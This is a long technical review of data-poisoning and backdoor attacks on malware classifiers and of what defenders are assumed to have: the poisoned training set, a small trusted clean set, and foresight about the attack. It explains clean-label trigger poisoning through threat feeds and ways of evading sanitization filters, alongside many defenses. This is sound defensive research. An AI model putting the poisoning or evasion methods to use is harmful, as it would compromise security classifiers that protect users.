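# What defenders against training-data poisoning are assumed to have and know

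## Poisoned training pipelines and what the defender is assumed to have

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training samples so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker intends. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known example to 2006, when researchers attacked a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

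Anyone testing a defense against poisoning must first decide whether the defender has the training data or only the finished model, whether the defender has any samples known to be clean, and whether the defender knows anything about how the attacker usually operates. These assumptions can determine whether the defense works. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2021) made three such assumptions about companies that build malware classifiers, which are programs that predict whether a file is safe to run. These companies often train on files sent in by strangers, so this section starts with how those files are used, from upload to finished classifier.

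### From threat feed to deployed classifier

Severi and colleagues estimate that a commercial malware classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labeled files. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes custom programs, several versions of every popular application, and code from many compilers. Security companies therefore often use threat feeds, which are services that collect files from many users, label them and pass them on.

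VirusTotal is one of these services. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, anyone can upload a file through a web page, a browser extension or a script. The service runs about 70 antivirus products on the file, returns the basic results to the uploader and shares them with the antivirus companies. It may also share the file itself with paying customers.

Someone has to choose a rule for combining seventy verdicts into one label. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built *EMBER2024*, a public research dataset of 3.2 million files, by collecting newly submitted files from VirusTotal and checking each one again at least 90 days later. Every file that looked harmless also had to go through a fresh scan at least 30 days after its first submission. They labeled a file benign if no product had flagged it by then, and malicious if five or more products from unrelated companies had. They discarded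 the rest. The waiting period matters, since 6,315 files that no product had flagged at first later met the threshold for malicious. Other datasets use different thresholds. In the older EMBER dataset, which Severi and colleagues used, at least 40 products had flagged every malicious file.

The company buys these labeled files and may add a small proprietary set that its own staff have vetted. It then turns each file into a fixed list of numbers, called features, such as the file's size, the number of sections in it or the count of certain text strings. In the older EMBER dataset, each file becomes a list of 2,351 numbers. This feature extraction is static, meaning it doesn't require running the file. A learning algorithm, often one that combines many decision trees, fits a classifier to the lists and their labels. The company ships the classifier to its customers, and it outputs 0 for benign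 files and 1 for malware.

The company has to keep retraining its classifier on newly collected files, because malware changes and older classifiers get worse at catching it. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* that each round of retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data.

### Where an attacker can enter

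The obvious way to poison the training data is through the upload page. Severi and colleagues judged other routes studied in earlier research, in which the attacker runs the training or supplies a ready-made model for the victim to adapt, to be a poor fit. Security companies are cautious and tend to train in-house, or at least to keep control of the training software. But they cannot easily inspect everything that arrives from a feed, because the volume is huge and inspection requires specialists.

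An attacker can upload a file, but the antivirus products still assign its label. To get malware labeled benign, the attacker would have to fool all of them, and an attacker who could do that would have little need to poison anything. It is easier to alter some features of a harmless program without breaking it, then upload it and let the antivirus products correctly label it benign. In this kind of attack, called clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not control the labels, and every poisoned sample has a label that looks correct. NIST uses malware feeds as its example of how this situation arises, and adds that clean-label backdoor attacks usually need more poisoned samples than attacks in which the attacker also sets the labels.

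Severi and colleagues altered a random selection of harmless Windows programs and ran them in an analysis sandbox. Every program they managed to alter kept its benign label. They also scanned the files with two commercial antivirus products, ESET and Norton, and no label changed. But VirusTotal uses about seventy products, and under the EMBER2024 rule a single false alarm would be enough to exclude a file. The test therefore shows that altered files can keep their benign labels, but not that all of them would. Still, the attacker needs to poison only a small fraction of the training set, and can see VirusTotal's results for a file by uploading it.

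Real cases are rare, and NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount outside the laboratory. But it does list an incident on VirusTotal in which someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to get that family misclassified. The incident shows that people have already tried to poison data by submitting samples, though NIST does not describe it as a backdoor.

### Backdoors, triggers and how to measure them

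Some poisoning attacks make a model worse at everything, and the owner can usually detect these by monitoring ordinary performance metrics. A backdoor is a learned link between a pattern the attacker chose and an output the attacker wants. It is harder to notice because it leaves the model's ordinary behavior unchanged.

The trigger in a backdoor attack on a malware classifier is a set of features with chosen values, which Utomo and colleagues write as {(f₁, v₁), …, (fₖ, vₖ)}, where feature f₁ takes the value v₁ and so on. The attacker writes these values into harmless programs and gets them into the training set. If the training set contains enough of these programs, the classifier learns to treat the combination as a sign of harmless software. After deployment, the attacker writes the same values into malware. A backdoor attack therefore needs access both to some of the training data and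 to the files that the finished model will classify.

The goal fits in three equations. Let F be the classifier that the company would have trained on clean data and B the one it actually trained. For an ordinary file x, and for a piece of malware m that carries the trigger, the attacker wants:

- B(x) = F(x), so that nothing looks wrong;
- F(m) = 1, meaning that a clean classifier would have caught the malware;
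- B(m) = 0, meaning that the backdoored one lets it through.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned. Severi and colleagues typically used 6,000 poisoned files in a training set of 600,000, a rate of 1%. All the poisoned files were in the benign half of the data, so about one benign file in fifty carried the trigger.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model misclassifies as the attacker wants. For malware, Utomo and colleagues count only files that the clean model detects and the backdoored model classifies as benign. Requiring detection by the clean model excludes malware that the classifier would have missed without the attack.

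The 2021 paper reports attack success as the backdoored model's accuracy on malware that carries the trigger, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. With a 1% poisoning rate and an 8-feature trigger, the best strategy reduced that accuracy to below 3% on a decision-tree classifier, which is a success rate above 97%. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1% on average. However, that attacker could change any feature freely. Only 17 features proved safe to change in real Windows files with a general-purpose tool, and an attacker limited to those succeeded about 44% of the time with the same strategy and poisoning rate.

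The poisoning rate alone is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. Utomo and colleagues kept the rate at 1% and the 17 trigger features fixed on a later version of the EMBER data. Success still ranged from about 6% to about 99%, depending on which values they gave the features and which harmless files they poisoned. They modified only the lists of numbers that represent the files, not real programs.

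### The defender's half of the threat model

A threat model specifies who is attacking, what they want, and what each side knows and can do. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) describe data poisoning as a game that starts with a clean training set. The attacker, who knows that set and the defender's algorithm, adds a limited number of poisoned points. The defender then trains on the mixture, trying to get a good model despite the attacker's efforts to make it bad. A result in this game depends on both players' resources, so a threat model has to cover both.

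Researchers have described the attacker far more carefully than the defender. NIST classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but has no matching classification for what the defender has. The threat-model section of the 2021 paper likewise describes five attackers, from one with almost complete control over the training data to one who can change only a few features, but no defender. The defender first appears four sections later, in tests of countermeasures. By contrast, *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), which presents an attack that needs very little poison, includes the defender's abilities in its threat model and assumes the victim can search the trained model for suspicious clusters and outliers.

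Severi and colleagues assume three things about their defender, who is said to:

1. "have access to the (poisoned) training data";
2. "have access to a small set of clean labeled data";
3. "know that the adversary will target the most relevant features".

They justify only the assumption of a clean set, arguing that it is common in the field and suits security companies, which often have trusted internal data.

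A defender with access to the training data has the contaminated training set, but nothing in it marks which samples are clean and which are poisoned. The defender can still search for groups of files that look odd, delete them and retrain.

A defender can have every training file without knowing which ones are poisoned. The clean set gives the defender files it can trust and compare the rest against. The paper does not specify how small the "small" clean set is. Another paper, *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), gives 10 harmless samples per class as an example.

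The defender is also assumed to have *foresight*, in that it knows the attacker will go for the most relevant features. This differs in kind from the other two assumptions. A company can buy data and pay analysts to vet files, but foresight is a belief about what the attacker will do, and the attacker can change plans. The foresight is also only partial, because the defender expects the trigger to be among the features that most influence the classifier but does not know which of those features the attacker picked, what values they take or how many files are poisoned.

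Recent defense papers make different assumptions about what the defender has and knows. *SCR* (2026), a method for finding poisoned images, gives its defender the training data and a small clean set, but no knowledge of the trigger, the target, the poisoning rate or even whether any poisoning took place. *SAGE* (2026) also gives its defender a few samples already verified as poisoned. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) gives its defender no data, only the ability to query the last part of a finished model. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author as the 2021 attack, doesn't assume a clean set but still assumes some advance knowledge of the attack.

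| Work | Kind of paper | Contaminated training set | Trusted clean set | Foresight about the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, 2021 | Attack | Yes | Yes, size not given | Trigger uses the most relevant features |
| Severi and colleagues, 2024 | Defense | Yes | No | Trigger uses relevant features; poison sits among benign samples |
| *SCR* | Defense | Yes | Yes | None |
| *SAGE* | Defense | Yes | Yes, plus known poisoned samples | None |
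| *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* | Defense | No | No | None |

### Why the kind of paper matters

The 2021 paper mainly claims that backdoor attacks work against malware classifiers, and a well-equipped defender is a harder test of that claim. A defender can always leave a resource unused, so a company with a clean dataset can defend itself at least as well as a company without one. An attack that beats the first company's best defense would therefore also beat any defense available to the second.

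Generous assumptions about what the defender has weaken a defense paper's results. A defense that works with a clean dataset may fail without one, so a company that doesn't have one learns little from the result.

Steinhardt and colleagues imagined an "oracle" defender who knows the true center of each class of data and deletes every point that lies too far from it. On a collection of film reviews, their attack still raised the error rate from 12% to 23% with only 3% poisoned data, which is bad news for real defenders, who don't know the true centers. On images of handwritten ones and sevens, the oracle held the error to 4% or less against every attack they tried, even with 30% poisoned data. But when the defender had to estimate the centers from the contaminated data, as a real one would, the error at that poisoning level reached 40%, so the oracle's success was almost no evidence that a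 real defender would succeed.

The argument for attack papers concerns the best defense that the defender's resources allow, but a paper can test only particular defenses. Severi and colleagues tried three methods for filtering out poisoned files. As they describe them, all three use the training data and the defender's foresight, but none uses the clean set. Granting the defender the clean set therefore did not make their test any harder for the attack, and a defender who used it might have done better.

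An attack paper can also report a successful defense, and that result should be checked for what it assumes about the defender. One of the three filters caught all the poison from the cruder triggers, but only when it used the most relevant features alone. A real company may not know in advance which features those are.

Defense papers, including *SCR* and *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, often justify assuming a clean set on the ground that earlier work did. Sharing the assumption makes results easier to compare, but it does not show that a company has the data. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues addressed this directly when they moved from attack to defense, and concluded that in security a clean set takes too much expert labor to be taken for granted.

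## Access to the contaminated training data

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), the defender sees only the contaminated training set D = D_c ∪ D_p, where D_c holds the clean samples and D_p the poisoned ones.

A defender with access to D may not know whether D_p is empty. A company can hold the data and suspect nothing, or learn from an incident that someone poisoned the data but be unable to identify any of the poisoned files. It may also have confirmed a few poisoned files, or know all of them.

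| What the defender has | What the defender can do with it |
|---|---|
| The contaminated training set | Look for odd groups of samples, delete them and retrain |
| Knowledge that the set contains poison | Withdraw the model; trace the poison, given an input that exposed the attack |
| A few confirmed poisoned samples | Search the rest of the set for similar samples |
| The identity of every poisoned sample | Delete exactly those and retrain, or try to remove their influence from the finished model |

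Apart from withdrawing the model, every step in the table needs some or all of the training data.

### Holding the data and suspecting nothing

*A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2022) studies a defender who does not know whether an attack has happened, which samples are poisoned or which classes they belong to. A company that buys training data from a threat feed is in this position until a problem appears.

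A defender with access to the contaminated training data can filter it. In the method Koh and colleagues describe, the defender scores each sample by how unusual it looks, for instance by its distance from the center of its class, then deletes a fixed share of the highest scorers, such as 5%, and trains on the rest. They tested five such filters and evaded all of them. One method was to place the poisoned points close together, so that each had near neighbors and did not register as isolated. With 3% poison, they raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. Their attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the defender's training procedure, which is more than a real attacker might know, and aimed to reduce overall accuracy rather than plant a backdoor.

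A filter that always deletes 5% of the training data does so even when the data is clean. Similarly, the clustering filter in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, always splits the samples of each class into two groups according to the network's internal responses to them, even if none are poisoned. Someone then has to decide which group, if either, is bad. This is easy in the library's own example, where the images labeled "five" include a group of fours with a small dot in the corner. Poisoned samples are harder to spot in a clean-label attack on a malware classifier, because every label is correct.

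### What else a filter needs

The filters that Severi and colleagues tried depend on more than their three stated assumptions. One filter, adapted from spectral signatures, finds the direction along which the benign files vary most, scores each file by its position along that direction, and deletes the top 15%. In each of six tests, it removed about 45,000 benign files and between 328 and 962 of the 6,000 poisoned ones. Deleting 15% at random would have removed about 900 poisoned files, so the filter did roughly as well as chance in five tests and much worse in the sixth.

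A figure like 15% is in effect a guess about the poisoning rate. Li and colleagues point out that a defender using a similar filter can't know a good value in advance. The clustering filter in the malware tests also relied on a guess, since it required at least 3,000 files to make a cluster, and a smaller batch of poison could not have formed one by itself.

After filtering, the defender must also retrain the model, which requires control of the training process and enough money for another run. Both are easier to assume for anti-malware companies, which tend to train in-house and retrain regularly, but the defender must keep that control until training starts. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) note in *Poison Forensics* that an attacker can get around a filter by breaching the server after the filter has run and before training begins.

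Retraining also makes filters harder to evaluate. On one neural network, the spectral filter raised detection of triggered malware from 41% to 64%, but it had removed poisoned and clean files at almost the same rate, so the gain can't have come from telling the two apart. *TraceGuard* (2026), a more recent filtering method, includes a check for this problem that compares its choices with other ways of discarding the same amount of data. A further control, the "all-poison oracle", retrains on every clean sample and no poisoned ones to show what a perfect filter would achieve.

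### A few confirmed poisoned samples

Confirmed poisoned examples give the defender something specific to search for, whereas a clean set only shows what normal data looks like. In its main experiments on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, *SAGE* gives the defender 22 verified images, made up of two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones.

Twenty-two images are far too few to train a detector on. The method instead trains a network on a separate image collection to place similar images close together, then freezes it. Each image x in the contaminated set gets the score

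ĝ(x) = Σⱼ exp(τ·s(x, j))·gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·s(x, j)),

where j runs over the verified images, s(x, j) is the similarity between x and image j, and gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ, which the network learns beforehand, controls how much the closest matches dominate. The score is a weighted vote by the verified images, and the defender deletes x if it reaches 0.5.

Against attacks that aim to get one chosen image misclassified, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average in every setting. Attack success fell to 5% or less, from as high as 100%. The defender deleted between 769 and 995 images, of which a third to a half were clean. The method was less effective against clean-label backdoors, the kind that matters for malware. Their success rate fell from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%, depending on the attack.

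The defender wrongly deleted far fewer clean images when its own clean images were spread evenly across classes. With two from each class, it wrongly deleted around 200, compared with between 1,500 and 2,200 when its own images were picked at random.

The experiments give the defender its two poisoned images, which a real defender would have to find. Poison made up 1% of the data, so an inspector who checked images at random and never missed poison would need to check about 200 to find two. But *SAGE* cites a test from the paper on Meta-Sift, another defense, in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poison of this type. At that rate, inspectors would need to check about 1,400 images to find two poisoned ones, and would pass about twelve others as clean. The experiments did not test what happens when poison gets into the verified clean images. They also did not test an attacker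 who makes the poisoned samples less alike, which would undermine the whole approach.

### Tracing poison after an incident

Confirmed poison is more likely to come from an attack that has already succeeded. Shan and colleagues start with an input that the deployed model got wrong and look for the training samples responsible. Their defender needs that exact input, the model and its parameters, the training process and the full training set. The method works by elimination:

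1. Estimate how the model's final layer would change if the model had not learned from a given training sample, and do this for every sample.
2. Split the samples into two groups according to those changes.
3. Adjust the model so that it forgets one group, then run the misclassified input again. If the model is at least as confident in its wrong answer as before, that group is innocent and the defender sets it aside.
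4. Split what is left and repeat until no more groups drop out.

The test in step 3 is ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ), where xₐ is the misclassified input, yₐ the wrong label, F the original model and F⁻ the model after forgetting. The loss ℓ is lower when the model is more confident in yₐ. The reasoning is that forgetting harmless data should not weaken the attack.

Shan and colleagues tried this on a backdoored malware classifier, a neural network trained on 600,000 files from the older EMBER dataset. On average, 99.2% of the files they traced were poisoned, and they found 98.2% of all the poisoned files, in under an hour. The poisoned samples they missed may not matter much. In a face-recognition backdoor where they missed about 3%, removing the missed samples lowered attack success by 0.08%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned samples lowered it by 1.02%.

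These are strong results, but the method relies on gradients, and many malware classifiers are built from decision trees, which don't have them. It also can't begin until someone notices that malware has got through. Even then, the classifier's mistake may be an ordinary error rather than the result of poisoning, and a trace covers only the attack behind that one input.

A successful trace would supply the confirmed poison that *SAGE* needs, but it would leave little more to find in the same data. The traced files would be more useful for screening the next delivery from the feed, at least until the attacker changes the trigger.

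A company would also want to know who uploaded the poison. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces attacks to people rather than samples, in a setting where many participants train a shared model on their own data. A threat-feed customer could do something similar only if it or the feed had kept records of who submitted each file.

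### When the defender knows every poisoned sample

If defenders traced all the poison, the safest remedy would be to delete it and retrain the model from scratch. As Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld observe in *Hard to Forget*, this completely removes the influence of the deleted data, but it takes a lot of computation. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result with less computation by adjusting the trained model.

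So far, machine unlearning has worked poorly against poison. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), none of the methods could fully undo the damage from labels an attacker had flipped. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models, giving each method a complete list of the poisoned samples. No method worked against every type of attack, even with a relatively large computing budget.

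One of their tests looks for traces that ordinary accuracy figures would miss. They added random noise ξ to some training samples, kept a record of it, and after unlearning computed

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖),

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise and g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the original, noise-free sample. If the model has really forgotten the noisy samples, g has nothing to do with ξ and I averages out to zero. An average above zero means that some influence remains.

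Later work has not overturned this result. *MUBox* (2025), which also assumes that the owner has already identified the poison, found that the success of unlearning varies significantly with the type of attack and its setting. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that unlearning currently offers limited benefit over retraining. A malware-detection company has even less reason to use unlearning, because it will soon retrain its model anyway. An attacker can also target the computation that unlearning is meant to save. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack by Marchant and colleagues in which deleting specially made poison pushes the unlearning error over its permitted limit and forces a full retraining.

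However, the success of retraining depends on how completely the defender has identified the poisoned samples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that when an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, retraining failed to remove the effects even though the defender knew 80% of the manipulated samples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the poison left in the data puts the trigger back into the new model.

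The malware tests show the same thing. On a decision-tree classifier, the clustering filter removed 3,825 of the 6,000 poisoned files, and the retrained classifier still missed about a quarter of the triggered malware. When another filter removed all 6,000 files poisoned with the same trigger, the retrained classifier missed less than 1%.

Unlearning can work better than retraining when the defender has an incomplete list of the poisoned samples. Selective Synaptic Dampening, an unlearning method, removed a simple backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the manipulated samples. It also lowered the model's accuracy, but Schoepf and Foster reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41% with a modified version. Unlearning is therefore worth trying on a neural network when the defender has found some of the poison but doubts that it has found all of it.

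### Four defenders

How much of this a company can do depends on what it kept.

A company with the raw files can cluster, filter, retrain and trace. It can also check a suspicious file by scanning it again, running it in a sandbox or giving it to an analyst. If its features seem inadequate, it can extract new ones.

A company that kept only feature vectors and labels can still do most of the computation these defenses require. The filters and the malware trace described above all worked on vectors. But the company cannot run a vector of 2,351 numbers as a program or submit it to an antivirus product, so it will struggle to confirm that any sample in a suspicious cluster is poisoned unless it can recover the original file.

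A company that deleted its feed data after training could have filtered the data before deleting it, but it had no incident to investigate then. After an incident, it can't trace the poison or remove the bad files and retrain on the rest. It can train on newly collected data, which helps only if the new collection doesn't also contain the attacker's files. Keeping the vectors would avoid much of this trouble and require little storage, since the vectors for 100 million files take up less than a terabyte at four bytes per number.

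A defender who downloaded a finished model never had the training data. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) assumes such a defender, who can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs. The method protects object detectors, which locate and name the things in an image. It makes many degraded copies of each incoming image, repairs them with an image-restoration model and keeps the detections that appear in most of them. In one test it cut attack success to 1.5% and raised the detector's average precision from 0.4% to 52%. The backdoor stays in the model, so the defender has to repeat the process for every new image. The method also depends on a model of what natural images look like, and a malware company would need some equivalent for executable files before it could use the method.

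## What a small trusted clean set is and what it makes possible

A trusted clean set is a small collection of labeled samples that the defender believes is free of poison. "Clean" covers four separate properties, and a set can have some without the others.

| Property | What it means | A set that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Free of poison | No attacker altered or planted any of the samples | Harmless programs with correct labels, some of which carry a trigger |
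| Correctly labeled | Every label is true | Files that nobody tampered with, labeled on the day they appeared, when some of the malware still fooled every antivirus product |
| Representative | The samples come from the same distribution as the clean part of the training data | A software company's own programs, which are authentic and correctly labeled but look alike |
| Large enough | There are enough samples for the job | Five files that experts drew at random from the feed and checked |

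Labeling errors of this kind happen even without an attacker. A company that built its clean set from first-day scans could have mislabeled as benign some of the EMBER2024 files that antivirus products flagged only later.

The number of samples needed depends on the use. One may be enough to choose between two explanations of the data, while a commercial malware classifier needs millions.

### Why a few trusted samples help

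Steinhardt and colleagues tested an oracle defender that knows the true center of each class. A trusted set lets a real defender estimate those centers without using poisoned data. On a collection of dog and fish photographs with 30% poison, the oracle kept the error rate to 4% or less, while the error rate for a defender who estimated the centers from the contaminated data rose from 1% to 22%.

Both defenders keep a sample x with label y only if it passes two tests:

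- ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y, so x lies within a fixed distance of its class center μ_y;
- |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_₋y⟩| ≤ s_y, so x is not too far from that center along the line joining it to the other class's center, μ_₋y.

The attacker beat the version that used estimated centers by putting almost all the poison in one place. This pulled the estimated center toward the poison and rotated the line between the two centers, so points far outside the original limits now passed.

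Collecting more data from the same source doesn't solve this. If a class has 30 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones, and the poisoned samples are all at distance R from the true center in the same direction, the average moves by 30/130 of R, or 23%, whether the class has a thousand samples or a million. The average of k trusted samples is also off, typically by 1/√k of the distance between a sample and its class center, which is 20% for 25 samples and 10% for 100. But this error shrinks as the set grows, and the attacker can't choose its direction.

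Knowing the centers is not always enough. The oracle did badly on film reviews, which Steinhardt and colleagues attribute to the 89,527 different words used as features. Many are irrelevant to the classification, which lets an attacker add poisoned points that still pass both tests.

### Choosing between two answers

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) covers a much worse case, in which half or more of the data may be fake. If the fake half looks just like the real half except that its average is different, no method can tell which half is real. A method can still produce a short list of candidate answers, one of which is accurate, and the defender can then use a few verified samples to choose from the list. The paper calls this the semi-verified model.

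Suppose a defender has 1,000 files, 500 real and 500 fake. One feature averages 10 in the real files and 20 in the fake ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The defender sees two clusters of equal size but can't tell which one contains the real files.

With one trusted file, the defender can almost certainly identify the real cluster. If the feature follows a bell curve, a real file has only a 0.6% chance of landing closer to 20 than to 10. The defender can then average all 500 untrusted files in the real cluster to estimate the true value with a typical error of about 0.09, compared with 2 from the trusted file alone.

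The choice gets harder when the candidates are closer together. If the fake average were 12, choosing with one trusted file would give the wrong answer 31% of the time, and bringing the risk back to 0.6% would take 25 trusted files.

A longer list of candidate answers requires only a few more trusted samples. Charikar and colleagues expect that about log(m) trusted samples can pick out the right one of m candidates. Suppose each sample rules out any given wrong answer half the time. With 1,000 candidates, 17 samples leave less than a 1% chance that any wrong answer survives, and with a million candidates, 27 samples are enough.

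All this depends on the untrusted data containing real information. Charikar and colleagues say that a large untrusted dataset is no help unless the defender assumes something about it, such as that a significant fraction is genuine. *A Data Prism* gives an exact limit for when people rate items and only some raters are reliable. If slightly more than one rater in sixteen is reliable and those raters make no mistakes, four random items per rater are enough, but with three the ratings may contain no information at all.

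More recent theory reduces the error that remains after the choice. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) reports that all earlier efficient methods for its version of the problem produced lists whose best candidate could still be quite inaccurate, and a trusted set can't improve on the best candidate. The paper's method reaches any chosen error ε with roughly log(L)/ε² trusted samples, where L is the length of the list. Neither L nor the number of trusted samples depends on how many features the data has, whereas a defender using only trusted samples would need more of them for every added feature. However, the proof assumes that the genuine data follows a bell curve of known shape in every direction, and the amount of untrusted data required grows exponentially with L. The result shows that few trusted samples can suffice in principle, but a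 malware-detection company could not run the method as it stands.

A backdoor attack on a malware classifier contaminates far less than half the data, but it raises a similar problem. Clustering may turn up a group of benign files that share odd features, which could be a trigger or the marks of an ordinary installer. In the attack by Severi and colleagues, about 2% of the benign files carried the trigger. If a group of that size were genuine software, a representative clean set of 250 benign files would contain about five of them, with only a 0.6% chance of containing none. With 30 benign files, the chance of containing none would be 55%, so their absence would be weak evidence of poisoning. Checking the group against the clean set also fails if the set is unrepresentative, because a company that never collected installers would mistake every installer for poison.

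### A reference for suspicious samples

The most direct use of a clean set is to measure how far other samples differ from it. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) does this with 250 clean images and a method called BaDLoss. The method relies on the model's loss on each training sample, which falls as the model learns. A trigger is a feature that ordinary images don't have, so the loss on triggered images tends to fall at an unusual speed. The model learns some triggers faster than normal features and others more slowly, so a defender who looks only for fast learning will miss some attacks.

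The method has four steps:

1. Put the 250 clean images into the training set and train a model for 30 epochs, or passes through the data.
2. Record the loss of every image after each epoch, which gives image i a trajectory sᵢ = (ℓᵢ,₁, ℓᵢ,₂, …, ℓᵢ,ₜ).
3. Find the 50 clean trajectories closest to sᵢ and use the average distance to them as the image's score.
4. Delete the 40% of images with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

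Alex and colleagues tested this defense on datasets that contained several backdoors at once. One was a clean-label attack, which added wavy stripes to images of a single class and left their labels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 8% after this defense, compared with 64% for the other defenses they tried. On a traffic-sign dataset, the rates were 10% and 84%.

Deleting 40% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images removed at least 16,000 clean ones, since only about 8% of the images were poisoned. The new model's accuracy fell only slightly, but a company that detects malware might lose more accuracy. Its most unusual harmless files are often rare or custom programs, and these are the files it most needs for avoiding false alarms.

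*SCR* deletes far less, because it also uses the clean set to decide where to draw the line. It normally takes 30 clean images per class and works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the contaminated data, then record its internal features hᵢ for every training image and for every clean reference.
2. Rebuild each training image's features as a weighted average of the references in its class, choosing the weights αᵢⱼ that give the closest match. The part left over is the residual, rᵢ = hᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ.
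3. In each class, look for a group of residuals that all point the same way, and estimate their common shift u. Flag the class if its shift is far larger than is usual for the other classes.
4. In a flagged class, score each image by how far its residual extends in the direction of u, and delete the images that score above a threshold.

To set the threshold, the defender rebuilds each reference from the other references in its class and scores it in the same way. The threshold is

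τ = s̄ + t·σ̂·√(1 + 1/m),

where s̄ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the m reference scores. The defender picks t so that a new clean image should exceed τ only about 1% of the time. Unlike a rule that deletes a fixed 15% or 40%, this doesn't require a guess about the poisoning rate.

Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, four of them clean-label, the method found an average of 99.7% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. Attack success averaged 0.5% after retraining. When the experimenters instead deleted the same number of images from each class at random, attack success stayed at 94%. The method deleted nothing from unpoisoned data. It worked less well with very few references, and detection improved little beyond around 30 per class.

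The class-flagging step would not work on a malware classifier. It subtracts the median shift across all classes from each class's shift, divides by the typical deviation from that median, and flags a class if the result is above 10. With only two classes, benign and malicious, the median lies halfway between their shifts, so the result is never above 1 and neither class is flagged. Two-class problems would need a different check, because without this step the method wrongly flagged between 47% and 63% of clean images.

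Having a clean set also guarantees very little by itself. In the *SCR* experiments, six rival methods given the same 30 clean images per class detected on average between 37% and 69% of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. Two others that used no clean images detected 53% and 66%, although the better one was given the attacker's target class and the number of poisoned samples.

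A defender can also use a clean set to generate more data. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains one network to produce artificial samples that resemble the trusted ones, then uses the enlarged set to train a "mimic" that behaves like a model trained on clean data. Samples that the mimic scores too low are treated as poisoned. Average accuracy was above 90% against four types of attack, none of them backdoors. The artificial samples can only reflect what the trusted ones contain, so generating more data is unlikely to supply a kind of software that is missing from the clean set.

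### Repairing a trained model

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model, usually on a small amount of new data. With a clean set, a defender can try to remove a backdoor this way without finding the poisoned data, or even having the original training data.

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, assume a trusted set that is too small to train an accurate model from scratch. Their method makes a frozen copy of the suspect model, then trains the original to stay accurate on the trusted images while making its internal representation of them as different as possible from the copy's. Training on the trusted images preserves the model's ordinary behavior but does not protect the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen output, so the retraining can break that link.

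With 500 trusted images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, this method repaired every backdoored model tested and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has over a million images, it needed 2.5% of the training set, or more than 25,000 images. The attacks tested worked by poisoning data. An attacker who could edit the model's parameters directly was able to plant backdoors that were harder to remove.

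Other repair methods use the clean set differently:

- *Fine-Pruning* runs clean images through the network and removes the parts that hardly respond, since a backdoor may depend on parts that ordinary inputs leave idle.
- *Neural Attention Distillation* fine-tunes one copy of the model to act as a teacher, then trains a second copy to imitate the teacher's internal responses.
- *Neural Cleanse* searches for a small pattern that pushes images into a given class. If one class needs an unusually small pattern, the defender treats that pattern as the likely trigger, adds it to images with their correct labels, and trains the model to ignore it.

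Success on small images may not carry over to larger problems. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested Neural Attention Distillation on three image datasets with its default settings. It was among the better defenses on the two simpler datasets, but on ImageNet it severely reduced the model's accuracy. Tuning might have helped, but a defender who doesn't know the attack has limited ways to tune the defense.

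All these repairs adjust or remove parts of a neural network. A malware classifier made of decision trees has no network to fine-tune, so a company that uses one would get more from its clean set by using it to filter the training data and then retraining.

### Checking the result

A clean set that the model never trained on can serve as a validation set. The defender measures the model's accuracy on it before and after applying a defense to see how much the defense lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

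Some defenses greatly reduce a model's accuracy even when the data contains no poison. Abad and colleagues ran 13 defenses on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 data. Average accuracy was 80% under one defense, 13% under another and below 4% under a third. Most of the papers they surveyed did not discuss how a defense affects a clean model.

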